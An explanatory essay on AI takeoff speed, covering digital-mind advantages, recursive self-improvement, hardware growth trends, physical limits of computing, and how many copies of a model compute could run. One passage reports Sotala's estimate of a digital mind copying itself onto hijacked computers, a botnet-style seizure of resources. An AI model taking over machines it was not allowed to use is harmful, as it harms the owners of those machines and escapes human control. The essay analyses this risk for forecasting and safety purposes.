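# Digital minds and takeoff speed: how hardware growth and self-modification shape the pace

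## Digital minds, their advantages, and the question of takeoff speed

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software on a computer. Engineers could design one piece by piece, train one on data, or copy one from a brain. An upload, or whole brain emulation, is a digital mind that reproduces the working structure of a particular person's brain. Nobody has made an upload yet. All digital minds need compute, or computing capacity. Researchers measure the amount of compute in floating-point operations (FLOP) and the rate in operations per second (FLOP/s).

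Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level machine intelligence to intelligence far above it. A takeoff is hard, or abrupt, if it happens too quickly for people to respond, and soft, or gradual, if it takes years or decades. *AI Takeoff*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, says a takeoff might be soft because the learning algorithm may be too demanding for the hardware, or because the AI may need feedback from the physical world, which arrives only in real time.

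Writers define takeoff speed differently. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) defines a hard takeoff as one in which an AI gains advantages and influence so fast that it becomes the dominant power before humans can properly react. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of discussion notes on philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, reports that he classifies takeoffs by duration, with a fast takeoff lasting minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines a slow takeoff by economic growth. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, it includes a complete doubling of world output over four years before growth gets faster still. Two people can therefore agree that the transition will take eighteen months and still classify its speed differently.

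The argument for expecting a takeoff is older than the term. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good called the result an intelligence explosion and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind.

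Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems improve AI systems, and the improved systems do the next round of work. It doesn't require a single program that rewrites its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through a whole research operation of AI agents, human staff, automated tests and computers. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term very broadly, to include cases where humans still do nearly all the work, cases where AI does all of it, and loops whose gains soon fade. In that sense the loop already exists. AI companies report that AI speeds up their own research, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts this as a version of it. Whether the loop can become strong enough to sustain itself is much less clear. Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Geoffrey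 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, consider that possibility in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026).

Good's argument implies that each successor would be better than the last, but it leaves open how much better and how long each would take to build. Both depend on what a digital mind could do that a team of human researchers cannot. Sotala set out to survey these advantages.

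### Sotala's four categories of advantage

For Sotala, an advantage is anything that could give digital minds more "optimization power" than humans, meaning a general ability to achieve goals. Optimization power includes intelligence, allies and resources. The survey sorts the advantages into four categories.

The simplest advantage digital minds have over people is that they can move to better hardware. A mind that runs only 10% faster than an equally skilled rival gains more than a month of extra thinking time every year.

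Self-improvement covers changes to the mind itself. In the easiest case, an AI that uses some standard algorithm comes across a paper with a better version and swaps it in. Such swaps can matter more than new machines. Sotala cites a report by US presidential science advisers on a benchmark problem in production planning, where performance improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for roughly 43,000. (That is one benchmark in a well-defined area of mathematics, and it's not obvious that minds have the same kind of slack in them.)

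The co-operative advantages of digital minds start with the ability to be copied. Producing a skilled human worker takes nine months of gestation and then two or three decades of upbringing and education, while copying a skilled digital worker requires only access to hardware that can run the copy. If the copies share one goal and lack self-interest, they also avoid the free-rider problem, in which each member of a large group leaves the work to the others because their own contribution hardly changes the outcome.

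Human handicaps, the things people do badly, are by default advantages for digital minds. For example, people asked how much a company will have grown in five years tend to answer an easier question, how fast it has been growing so far. A digital mind might be able to edit that shortcut out of itself, and an AI that resembles no human brain might never have had it.

Bostrom later made his own list, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces. Its ten entries, grouped into hardware and software, overlap heavily with Sotala's. Both lists include copying, shared goals, exchange of memories and new mental modules. Neither list proves Good's conclusion. A commentary on Sotala's survey at IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, calls the case for decisive machine advantages "reasonably powerful" but incomplete, because an intelligence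 explosion requires advantages that help a machine design better machines. Immunity to boredom would help with that, but skill at reading human voices probably wouldn't.

### Two questions: hardware growth and modifiability

In his discussion section, Sotala reduces the survey to two questions: what do hardware growth curves look like, and how modifiable are minds? Modifiability means how easily a mind, or someone else, can understand and improve it. The table shows which advantages he ties to each question.

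| Advantage | Category | Depends on hardware growth | Depends on modifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing power in general | Hardware | Wholly | Not listed |
| Parallel power and memory | Hardware | Wholly, as a form of processing power | Yes |
| Better algorithms | Self-improvement | Not listed | Implied |
| New mental modules | Self-improvement | In part | Yes |
| Modifiable motivation | Self-improvement | Not listed | Implied |
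| Copying | Co-operation | In part | Not listed |
| Perfect co-operation | Co-operation | Not listed | Yes |
| Better communication | Co-operation | In part | Yes |
| Transfer of skills | Co-operation | Not listed | Yes |
| Overcoming biases | Human handicaps | In part | Yes |

Better algorithms and modifiable motivation are marked "implied" because Sotala's discussion puts them in neither list, but his conclusion says that nearly everything apart from hardware and copying relies on minds being sufficiently modifiable, and both plainly involve changing the mind.

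Copying is the only co-operative advantage in the table that requires no insight into how the mind works, because anyone can duplicate a file without understanding it. So a digital mind that nobody can improve could still run faster and in more copies as hardware grows. A mind that is easy to modify but short of hardware could trade skills and shed biases, but only a few copies of it could run. Several advantages depend on both hardware and ease of modification, so an increase in one helps more when there is plenty of the other.

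Bostrom's own formula for takeoff speed, which the notes in *Superintelligence 6* set out, helps to place the two factors:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

The numerator in this formula, optimization power, is the effort put into making the system smarter. The denominator, recalcitrance, is how hard the system is to improve. More hardware can raise optimization power by letting more digital researchers run, or the same number run faster. Greater modifiability lowers recalcitrance. If optimization power doubles and recalcitrance halves, progress is four times as fast.

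Sotala argues that the faster hardware advances, the steeper the takeoff will be. An earlier version of the survey, *From Mostly Harmless to Civilization-Threatening* (Sotala 2010), argued that digital minds will have a larger advantage the more hardware improves before they arrive. Such a stock of surplus hardware is called a hardware overhang. Sotala also did not think a halt in hardware progress would provide lasting protection. He cites a physical limit of about 10⁴⁰ operations per second for a one-kilogram computer of ordinary matter. His highest estimate for running an upload in real time is 10²⁵ FLOP/s, about fifteen orders of magnitude lower.

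Sotala is more tentative about modifiability. General intelligence might have a core that a compact theory could describe, as with relativity, or it might be a collection of special tricks that evolution or engineers added one at a time. In the second case improvement could be difficult and slow, although a mind could still search through variants of its own design. Sotala expected uploads to be hard to modify if neuroscience hadn't caught up by the time they arrived. He was more hopeful about artificial minds, because designers can build them to be easy to understand and even let them read their own design documents. That assumption fits a hand-written program better than a network that learned from data.

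Corporations, governments and universities are already more powerful than any individual, and the researcher James Bach argued in 2010 that AI would strengthen such organisations without creating anything fundamentally new. Sotala agrees in part, since an organisation can add people to work on more things in parallel. But it can't make its members think faster or design new mental modules for them, and it tends to lose efficiency as it grows. Bach's argument is strongest for a digital mind whose only advantage is copying, since a thousand copies who bargain and quarrel as people do would look much like a large firm that can recruit very cheaply.

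### Sotala's caution about hard takeoff

Sotala suggests that the hard takeoff scenario may have had a disproportionate share of attention, although his survey reads like a list of reasons to expect one. He accepts the usual safety argument that planning for a mind that reaches superintelligence within hours or weeks is conservative, because that case leaves the least time to prepare. But he objects that arguments over whether a hard takeoff is plausible draw attention away from slower paths that are also dangerous.

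In one such path, digital minds stay fairly weak for a long time, until a breakthrough in hardware or software suddenly makes them much more powerful. In another, coalitions hold each other in check until something upsets the balance. Both scenarios blur the line between soft and hard takeoffs. A transition can take twenty years with most of the change happening in a single year, and people who had grown used to weak digital minds might struggle to respond. The length of a takeoff and the speed of its fastest period are therefore worth estimating separately.

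### Four shapes of growth

Arguments about takeoff speed lean on four words for growth: linear, exponential, super-exponential and singular. Suppose some measure of capability starts at 1.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Super-exponential, not singular | Singular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 | 5 |
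| 5 | 6 | 32 | 720 | no finite value |

Linear growth adds the same amount each year, here 1, so the percentage rate falls. Exponential growth keeps the percentage rate constant, here at 100% a year. In super-exponential growth, the percentage rate keeps rising. The fourth column of the table, for example, multiplies by 2, then 3, then 4, and so on; its values become enormous but are finite at every date. Singular growth is the special case of super-exponential growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. The last column follows the formula 5/(5 − t), where t is the year. Its first doubling takes two and a half years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into five years.

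A single equation produces three of the four shapes. If capability A grows at a rate of kAᵖ, where k is a constant, growth is linear when p is 0, exponential when p is 1, and singular when p is above 1. The last column has p = 2 and k = 1/5. Integrating 5/A² from A = 1 to infinity adds up the time each small gain takes, and the total is exactly 5 years. The same sum for exponential growth has no finite total, so exponential growth never reaches infinity.

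Forethought shows that super-exponential growth isn't always singular, though it's easy to assume it is because so many models use this equation. The singularity comes from the equation's form. If the rate of change is A log A, for instance, A eventually grows faster than any exponential but remains finite at every date.

The early years can also mislead. In year 4 the singular process has only caught up with the linear one, and the exponential is more than three times as high. A year later the singular process has passed all the others. Forethought concludes from the mathematics that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion.

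Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, collected nine meanings of "technological singularity", one of which involves infinite progress. He remarked that few people, if any, find that one plausible. He still defends singular models, which predict infinite growth, because such a model can fit well for a while before a factor it left out takes over and the model fails.

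Human population is the standard example. The essay *1960* illustrates the pattern with a population that doubles in 1,000 years, then in 500, then in 250, then in 125, and so becomes infinite around the year 2000. In 1960, the scientist Heinz von Foerster fitted such a curve to real population figures and got a date of 2026, give or take a few years. *Singularity as phase transition* (2011) noted from United Nations projections that the trend was already breaking down, mainly because of falling fertility. The curve would have failed even without that, because a human population can't do much more than double in a generation, and a generation takes decades however many people there are.

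## How fast computing hardware grows, and what could bend the curve

Sotala first asked what hardware growth curves look like. The usual answer is Moore's law, a name that now covers several curves with very different growth rates. In 1975 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, expected the number of components on a chip to double about every two years. Sandberg, in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), notes that people have since formulated the law in many incompatible ways. He prefers to track price-performance, the computing capacity a dollar buys, because speed alone doesn't capture a computer's practical effect.

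Two sets of measurements cover most of the trends that matter for AI. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues gathered public data on about 500 machines from 2019 to early 2025 and fitted trends to those that ranked in the world's top ten when they started up. Most of the newer figures come from *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, dated November 2026.

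Epoch AI measures the world's stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents, named after the NVIDIA chip that dominated AI training from 2023. In January 2026, its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated the stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. An analysis in its *Data Insights* from the same month estimated that global capacity was doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3× a year.

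| Curve | Growth per year | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | about 1.4× | Moore's 1975 rule; slower in recent years | Moore |
| Clock speed of one processor | about 1.02× | 2004 to 2024 | Intel's fastest desktop chips |
| Energy efficiency of leading AI supercomputers | 1.34× | 2019 to early 2025 | Pilz and colleagues |
| Price-performance of AI chips | 1.49× | 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI |
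| Performance of leading AI supercomputers | 2.5× | 2019 to early 2025 | Pilz and colleagues |
| AI computing power sold each quarter | 2.5× | since 2024 | Epoch AI |
| World stock of AI computing power | about 3.3× | estimate of January 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Largest single AI data centre | 3.3× | August 2024 to May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Compute to train a frontier language model | 5× | since 2020 | Epoch AI |

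The growth rate for the largest data centre is less certain than some of the others. It is based on about ten record-holders, and when Epoch AI varied the data to allow for measurement error, its estimates ranged from 2.3× to 5.1× a year. But the differences between the curves are too large to be noise. Clock speeds have barely changed in twenty years, while the compute that goes into a leading language model has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020.

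### Why single processors stopped getting much faster

For decades, engineers could make transistors smaller and faster without making chips run hotter. The power a switching transistor draws is proportional to CV²f, where C is its capacitance, V the voltage and f the number of switches per second. If engineers shrink every dimension by a factor of 1.4, capacitance and voltage each fall by 1.4 and the frequency can rise by 1.4, so each transistor draws half as much power and takes up half the area. The chip then holds twice as many transistors, each running 40% faster, and gives off no more heat per square millimetre. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM.

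It broke down around 2005 because the voltage couldn't fall much further. Below a certain point a transistor leaks current even when it is switched off. With the voltage fixed, the same shrink and the same rise in frequency leave each transistor drawing as much power as before in half the area, which doubles the heat per square millimetre. Chipmakers mostly gave up on raising the frequency and spent the extra transistors on more processors working side by side. Intel's fastest desktop chip ran at 3.8 GHz in 2004 and 6.2 GHz in 2024. (Chips also do more work per clock cycle now, so this understates the gain somewhat.)

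An H100 runs at under 2 GHz, slower than the 2004 chip, yet it can perform about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second because thousands of arithmetic units work at once. Neural networks suit this design because they mostly multiply large tables of numbers, which is easy to split up. The largest conventional supercomputers improved by only 1.45× a year between 1994 and 2023. Pilz and colleagues attribute the faster growth of AI machines to specialised chips and to companies increasing their investment much faster than governments had. Work that has to happen in sequence gains far less from parallel hardware, a limit that Amdahl's law quantifies.

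### Compute as a product of factors

Training compute grows 5× a year while price-performance grows by about 1.5×, so most of the growth must come from something other than better chips. In the simplest accounting,

compute for a training run = dollars spent × compute per dollar

Epoch AI finds that training costs are rising 3.5× a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49× annual improvement in price-performance gives about 5.2×, close to the measured 5× growth in training compute. Spending therefore contributes much more to the growth than price-performance does. Spending growth also seems to have sped up, since Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found costs growing 2.4× a year from 2016. If spending stopped rising and price-performance kept improving at its current rate, training compute would grow about 1.5× a year, and a tenfold increase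 would take almost six years instead of 17 months.

The same growth can be split by machines and time instead of by money. Pilz and colleagues report that the number of chips in a leading AI supercomputer and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6× a year, which gives the 2.5× in the table. The performance of company-owned machines grew faster, at 3.0× a year, when the count includes the low-precision arithmetic that AI increasingly uses. The largest training runs also got 1.4× longer each year, and 3.0 × 1.4 gives 4.2×, the growth in training compute that other researchers had measured. Runs can't keep lengthening at this rate for long, because after four years a 100-day run would become one of more than a year, and a developer would do better to wait for newer chips.

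A third factor is the share of available hardware that goes to one run. The largest training run with a public estimate, Grok 4's, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Fifteen million H100s working at 40% of their peak could do that in about a day. In principle, a single run could use far more of the world's hardware than any has so far, but companies need most of their chips to serve customers and run experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that final training runs use about a tenth of a developer's research compute. On that assumption, a developer that put all its research compute into training would get a one-time tenfold increase, equal to less than a year and a half of growth at the current rate.

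### S-curves and plateaus

A single technology usually follows an S-curve. The standard equation is dP/dt = rP(1 − P/K), where P is performance, K its ceiling and r the initial percentage growth rate. At 1% of the ceiling, the percentage growth rate is still 99% of r, so a chart looks exponential. Halfway to the ceiling, the rate has fallen to half of r. Data from the early part of the curve are therefore very little help in estimating the ceiling.

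Sandberg ran into this problem when he fitted S-curves to decades of price-performance data. His median estimate was that about 20 orders of magnitude of improvement were still to come, with a 95% probability of at least five. That gap is so wide that the fit is weak evidence about when growth will end, though it suggests the end isn't near.

Computing has also moved through several technologies, from relays to vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. Progress in each could level off without ending the overall trend, provided the next was ready in time. Chip generations follow a smaller version of this pattern. Epoch AI found that price-performance rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. That jump isn't visible in the 49% average, but the average holds up over a longer period. The GB300, a Blackwell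 chip, is about 37 times as cost-effective as NVIDIA's P100 from 2016, which also works out to about 49% a year.

Part of a chip's price is profit, so price-performance can rise without new technology. Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.6 times as much performance per dollar as the average chip bought in late 2025. That comparison overstates the TPU's advantage, because Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and NVIDIA's at what customers pay. Still, stronger competition could raise price-performance for a few years even if chips stopped improving.

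If chip production stopped growing, the world's stock of chips would grow linearly, so the hardware available to digital minds would keep increasing for years. When sales grow 2.5× a year, the last two years account for about 84% of all chips ever sold. If sales then stayed flat, the stock would grow by 60% in the first year, 38% in the second and 27% in the third, ignoring chips that wear out.

### Power, chips and money in late 2026

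Pilz and colleagues expect electricity to be the main constraint. Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, needed about 300 megawatts. If the trends hold, the leading supercomputer in June 2030 will need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors, along with two million chips and $200 billion of hardware. They think the industry could probably supply the chips and the money, but no existing industrial site draws close to that much power. Companies might avoid this limit by spreading a training run over several sites. A site with a fixed power supply could still get faster by replacing its chips, but only by 1.34× a year, the rate at which energy efficiency improves.

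Power supply hasn't stopped growth so far. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts AI's total power draw in July 2026 at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build. The largest site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects no site to be meaningfully larger until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion should then reach 3.7 million by January 2028. A chart of the largest site's capacity would show a plateau of a year or more followed by a jump, and someone who saw only the plateau might conclude that the trend had ended.

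Chip production is still growing fast, though more slowly than in 2023. The computing power sold each quarter grew roughly 6× that year and has grown 2.5× a year since. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before NVIDIA's next generation of chips, Rubin. But Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply.

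AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which only a few companies make. When a model is answering users, memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year by an index that includes memory and communication between chips, while computing power alone grew 2.6×. So memory performance did not hold back the chips that reached customers, although a memory shortage could still limit how many chips reach them.

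Money may be the first constraint on hardware growth. In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to fund further increases from savings, lenders or shareholders. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a LessWrong post, puts the cost of a 5-gigawatt campus at $140 billion for computing equipment and $60 billion for buildings, cooling and power. If training costs grow 3.5× a year, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost $150 billion in four years.

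Growth could slow well before investors reach their spending limit. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors facing uncertain returns on hundreds of billions of dollars will invest in stages, checking how the products sell before deciding whether to spend more. Larger projects also take longer to finish, so each stage takes longer than the last.

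### Physical ceilings

Physics allows far more computing than any of these constraints do. Sotala's limit of 10⁴⁰ operations a second for a kilogram of ordinary matter comes from the physicist Seth Lloyd, who also calculated a limit of 10⁵⁰ for exotic matter that explodes during the calculation. The higher figure follows from a rule of quantum mechanics that a system with energy E can move between distinguishable states at most 2E/πħ times a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. One kilogram converted entirely to energy is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which gives 5.4 × 10⁵⁰. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and weighs very roughly a kilogram with its cooler, which puts it more than twenty orders of magnitude below even the limit for ordinary matter.

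Individual switches have less room to get faster. When a switch flips more than about 10¹⁵ times a second, the energy involved begins to break chemical bonds. Sandberg puts current computers about five orders of magnitude below the hard limit.

Heat sets another limit. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Colossus needed 300 megawatts for a peak of 2 × 10²⁰ operations a second, or 1.5 × 10⁻¹² joules per operation, which is about 500 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit. But an operation on 16-bit numbers erases many bits. If it erases a thousand, Colossus used about 500,000 times the minimum, and efficiency gains of 1.34× a year would close that gap in roughly 45 years.

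Landauer's bound applies only to erasing bits. A computer that ran every step reversibly could in principle get below it, but nobody has built a practical one. A machine at room temperature that erased one bit in each of 10⁴⁰ operations a second would give off more than a million times as much power as humanity uses. Heat would therefore stop the growth of machines of the present kind long before they reached Lloyd's limits.

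### What a compute slowdown would do to AI capabilities

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tried to estimate how much a slowdown in the growth of computing power would delay AI progress. They measure progress by time horizon, a metric from the AI evaluation organisation METR. A system with a one-hour time horizon completes half of the software tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of leading systems doubled about every seven months.

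The study's model has two equations:

Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

In the first, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A. In the second, algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute E. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find. When E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. So if all research compute grows at a rate g, AC grows at (1 + λ/β)g, because compute is used both to train models and to run the experiments that improve algorithms.

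Both the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute grew exponentially from 2018 or 2019 to 2025. In the model, both can grow exponentially only if F is a power law, which makes the growth rate of the horizon proportional to that of compute. If the growth rate of compute halves, a horizon that doubled every seven months would double every fourteen.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% once they corrected for how efficiently each model used its compute. They don't consider this decisive, because the test covers only two families and the line flattens a little at the top.

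The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, as reported by *The Information*, in which growth slows from about 2028. This slowdown delays a one-month time horizon from 2029 to 2033. If the system has to succeed 80% of the time instead of half, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones slip further because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. For the same reason, the delay to a one-week horizon rises from two years to seven when the model allows for the flattening.

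The model's most important assumption is that only compute limits algorithmic progress. More or better AI researchers therefore make no difference, which rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. When human researchers are added to the model, halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But that calculation assumes staff numbers grow at their usual pace, not that millions of AI researchers arrive at once. In a July 2026 note that links to the slowdown paper, researchers at METR say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

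Recent progress also fits the model imperfectly. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* notes that time horizons grew faster in 2024 and 2025, although compute costs were growing no faster than before. It attributes this to new methods such as large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. If one new method can produce about two years' worth of ordinary progress, compute limits progress less than the equations suggest. Even so, the post's best guess is that growth in time horizons will slow in 2026 or 2027.

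The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that reinforcement learning can keep delivering such gains. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he argues that its results improve surprisingly little as compute increases. Most of its benefit comes from letting models reason at greater length, which requires extra compute for every answer. Meanwhile, growth in pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, had stalled. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (February 2026), Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He thought developers could still increase reinforcement learning tenfold before it used as much compute as pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again after that. These increases would delay the slowdown but not prevent it, and the method works only for skills where a computer can check the result.

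An essay on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) reaches a similar view by looking at hardware. It predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so another scale-up as large as the one since ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years instead of about six. In November 2026, Epoch AI's capabilities index for the best models was still rising at 14 points a year, as it had since late 2024. That doesn't count against Ord, whose predicted slowdown starts in 2027.

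*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that progress would remain fast even if investment stopped growing as a share of the economy. Better algorithms multiply effective compute by about 3 a year and better hardware by about 1.4, so together they increase it about 4.2× a year, or tenfold every 1.6 years. The algorithmic rate may not hold, because researchers measured it while their experimental compute was growing several-fold a year. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, with their λ/β of about 0.95, experimental compute that grew only 1.4× a year would eventually slow algorithmic progress to about 1.4× a year too. Effective compute would then take three and a half years to grow tenfold. Whether the reply or the model is closer to the truth depends on how much AI systems can improve algorithms without more hardware for experiments.

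## What more hardware gives a mind: speed, copies and size

The operator of a digital mind can use extra compute to run the mind faster, run more copies of it, or run a larger mind or one that thinks for longer. These uses have different limits. For example, hardware that could run thousands of extra copies may barely speed up a single one.

### Speed

Serial speed is how fast a mind gets through steps that have to happen one after another. Digital minds could have an enormous advantage here, because neurons fire at most about 200 times a second and a modern processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second. Bostrom, in the list that AI Impacts reproduces, infers that anything a brain does in under a second can't involve much more than a hundred sequential steps. The ten-million-fold ratio compares components, so it doesn't measure how much faster a digital mind would think. A large language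 model, for example, performs hundreds of billions of operations to produce a single word.

Spreading those operations over many processors helps only up to a point. The computer architect Gene Amdahl gave the limit in 1967:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

Here f is the fraction of the work that can be split among processors, and n is the number of processors. If f is 0.95 and n is 1,000, the speed-up is 1/(0.05 + 0.00095), or about 19.6. A million processors would still give a speed-up of just under 20, because adding processors doesn't shorten the remaining 5% of the work.

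Sandberg describes the same limit as a critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each depends on the result of the one before. Adding up a million numbers takes about a million steps on one processor, but only about 20 rounds if enough processors add them in pairs. But when three bodies orbit each other, each position depends on the previous ones, so extra processors can't calculate later positions before earlier ones.

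John Gustafson replied to Amdahl in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on larger problems. Suppose 1,000 processors finish a job in an hour, of which three minutes are serial. One processor would need those three minutes plus 1,000 times the other 57, or about 950 hours, so the larger machine does about 950 times as much work in an hour. The two laws are compatible because Amdahl's assumes a fixed problem and Gustafson's assumes a fixed time. Extra processors might therefore not make a mind's thoughts arrive sooner, but they could let the mind weigh more considerations at once.

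Language models have a long critical path because they write in tokens, fragments that average about three-quarters of a word, and each token depends on the ones before it. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* puts human thinking at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 8 tokens a second. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* found leading models generating between 30 and 60 tokens a second. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 generates 52.8, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 78.1, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026), from the chipmaker Cerebras, claims a top speed of 750 tokens a second for an OpenAI model on the company's hardware, about 90 times the human figure.

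Each token may accomplish less for a model than for a person, though. On software tasks that take a skilled person an hour, Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens. At 50 tokens a second, that takes 33 minutes to five and a half hours. So a model that writes six times as fast as a person thinks can still take longer than the person to finish a hard task. At 750 tokens a second, the same work would take 2 to 22 minutes.

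Memory accounts for much of the delay. To produce each token, the chips have to read the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Epoch AI works through the case of Kimi K2.6, an open model whose trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200 chips can in theory read 576 terabytes a second, so one pass through the weights takes 0.87 milliseconds, which would allow about 1,150 tokens a second. Tests on real hardware suggest that racks achieve only about 30% of that reading speed and lose another 5 milliseconds per step to communication and other overheads. Each step then takes about 8 milliseconds, or roughly 125 steps a second. Even infinitely fast memory would allow only 200. (A rack with very few users can skip some of the weights, so these figures are rough.)

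Engineers can shorten the critical path with speculative decoding, in which a small, quick model guesses the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. This can triple the speed of generation. Adding chips is less reliable, because chips that share a model have to exchange data. Cerebras says that beyond a certain point, more hardware makes the model slower. It instead makes a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of memory beside the processing cores. Cerebras has an interest in stressing its rivals' weakness, but the 5 milliseconds of overhead in Epoch AI's estimate suggest the weakness is real.

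A fast mind also has to wait for the rest of the world. As Sandberg points out, the faster a processor runs, the more cycles pass before a machine it controls responds. To a mind that thinks 100 times as fast as a person, a one-day experiment lasts 100 days.

### Copies

The basic sum for copies is simple:

number of copies = compute available / compute per copy

Sotala estimated how many copies a digital mind could make if it took over other people's computers as well as the best malware writers do. The largest networks of hijacked machines had about 350,000 members. He based the power of each machine on Folding@home, where 290,000 volunteers' computers together performed about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3.4 × 10⁹ each, and assumed that future computers would be a hundred times faster. A hijacked network of 350,000 machines would then perform about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, enough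 to run 12,000 copies of a mind that needed 10¹³.

This estimate depends almost entirely on the last number, the operations a second that a mind needs. Sotala cites estimates from 10¹¹ to 10¹⁴ for an artificial mind and from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ for an upload. At 10¹⁸, the whole network couldn't run even one upload in real time. The estimate also ignores communication between computers. A mind that needed 10¹³ operations a second would have to run across about 29 home computers, and exchanging data over the internet could make it very slow.

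For a 2026 model, the same calculation can start from measured speeds. Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6 produces about 400,000 tokens a second across all its users. At 35 tokens a second each, that is about 11,400 copies, so one rack could run nearly as many copies as Sotala's entire network. The estimate may be too high. On racks of the newer GB300, SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* measured output equivalent to about 88,000 tokens a second per 72 chips, although with a larger model and no speculative decoding.

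Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. Roughly half of its compute that year went to running models for users. A GB200 does about 2.5 times as many sixteen-bit operations a second as an H100, so that half equals about 4,800 GB200 racks, enough to run some 55 million copies of Kimi K2.6 on short documents. With 128,000 tokens of input per request, as in long programming jobs, output falls about 40-fold and the count drops to 1.4 million. Both figures are probably too high, because older chips run such models less efficiently.

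One running copy of a model isn't equivalent to one human worker. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many human workers GPT-5 could match on the tasks it could do. It put the model's output at 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking for eight hours uses about 240,000, so by that measure GPT-5 would equal 80 million people. A second method, based on the tokens GPT-5 needed for an hour's software work, gives 2.4 to 24 million. The combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's compute by a common estimate for the brain, 10¹⁵ operations a second, gives only about 100,000. A claim that a company could run "millions of digital workers" therefore means little without the counting method.

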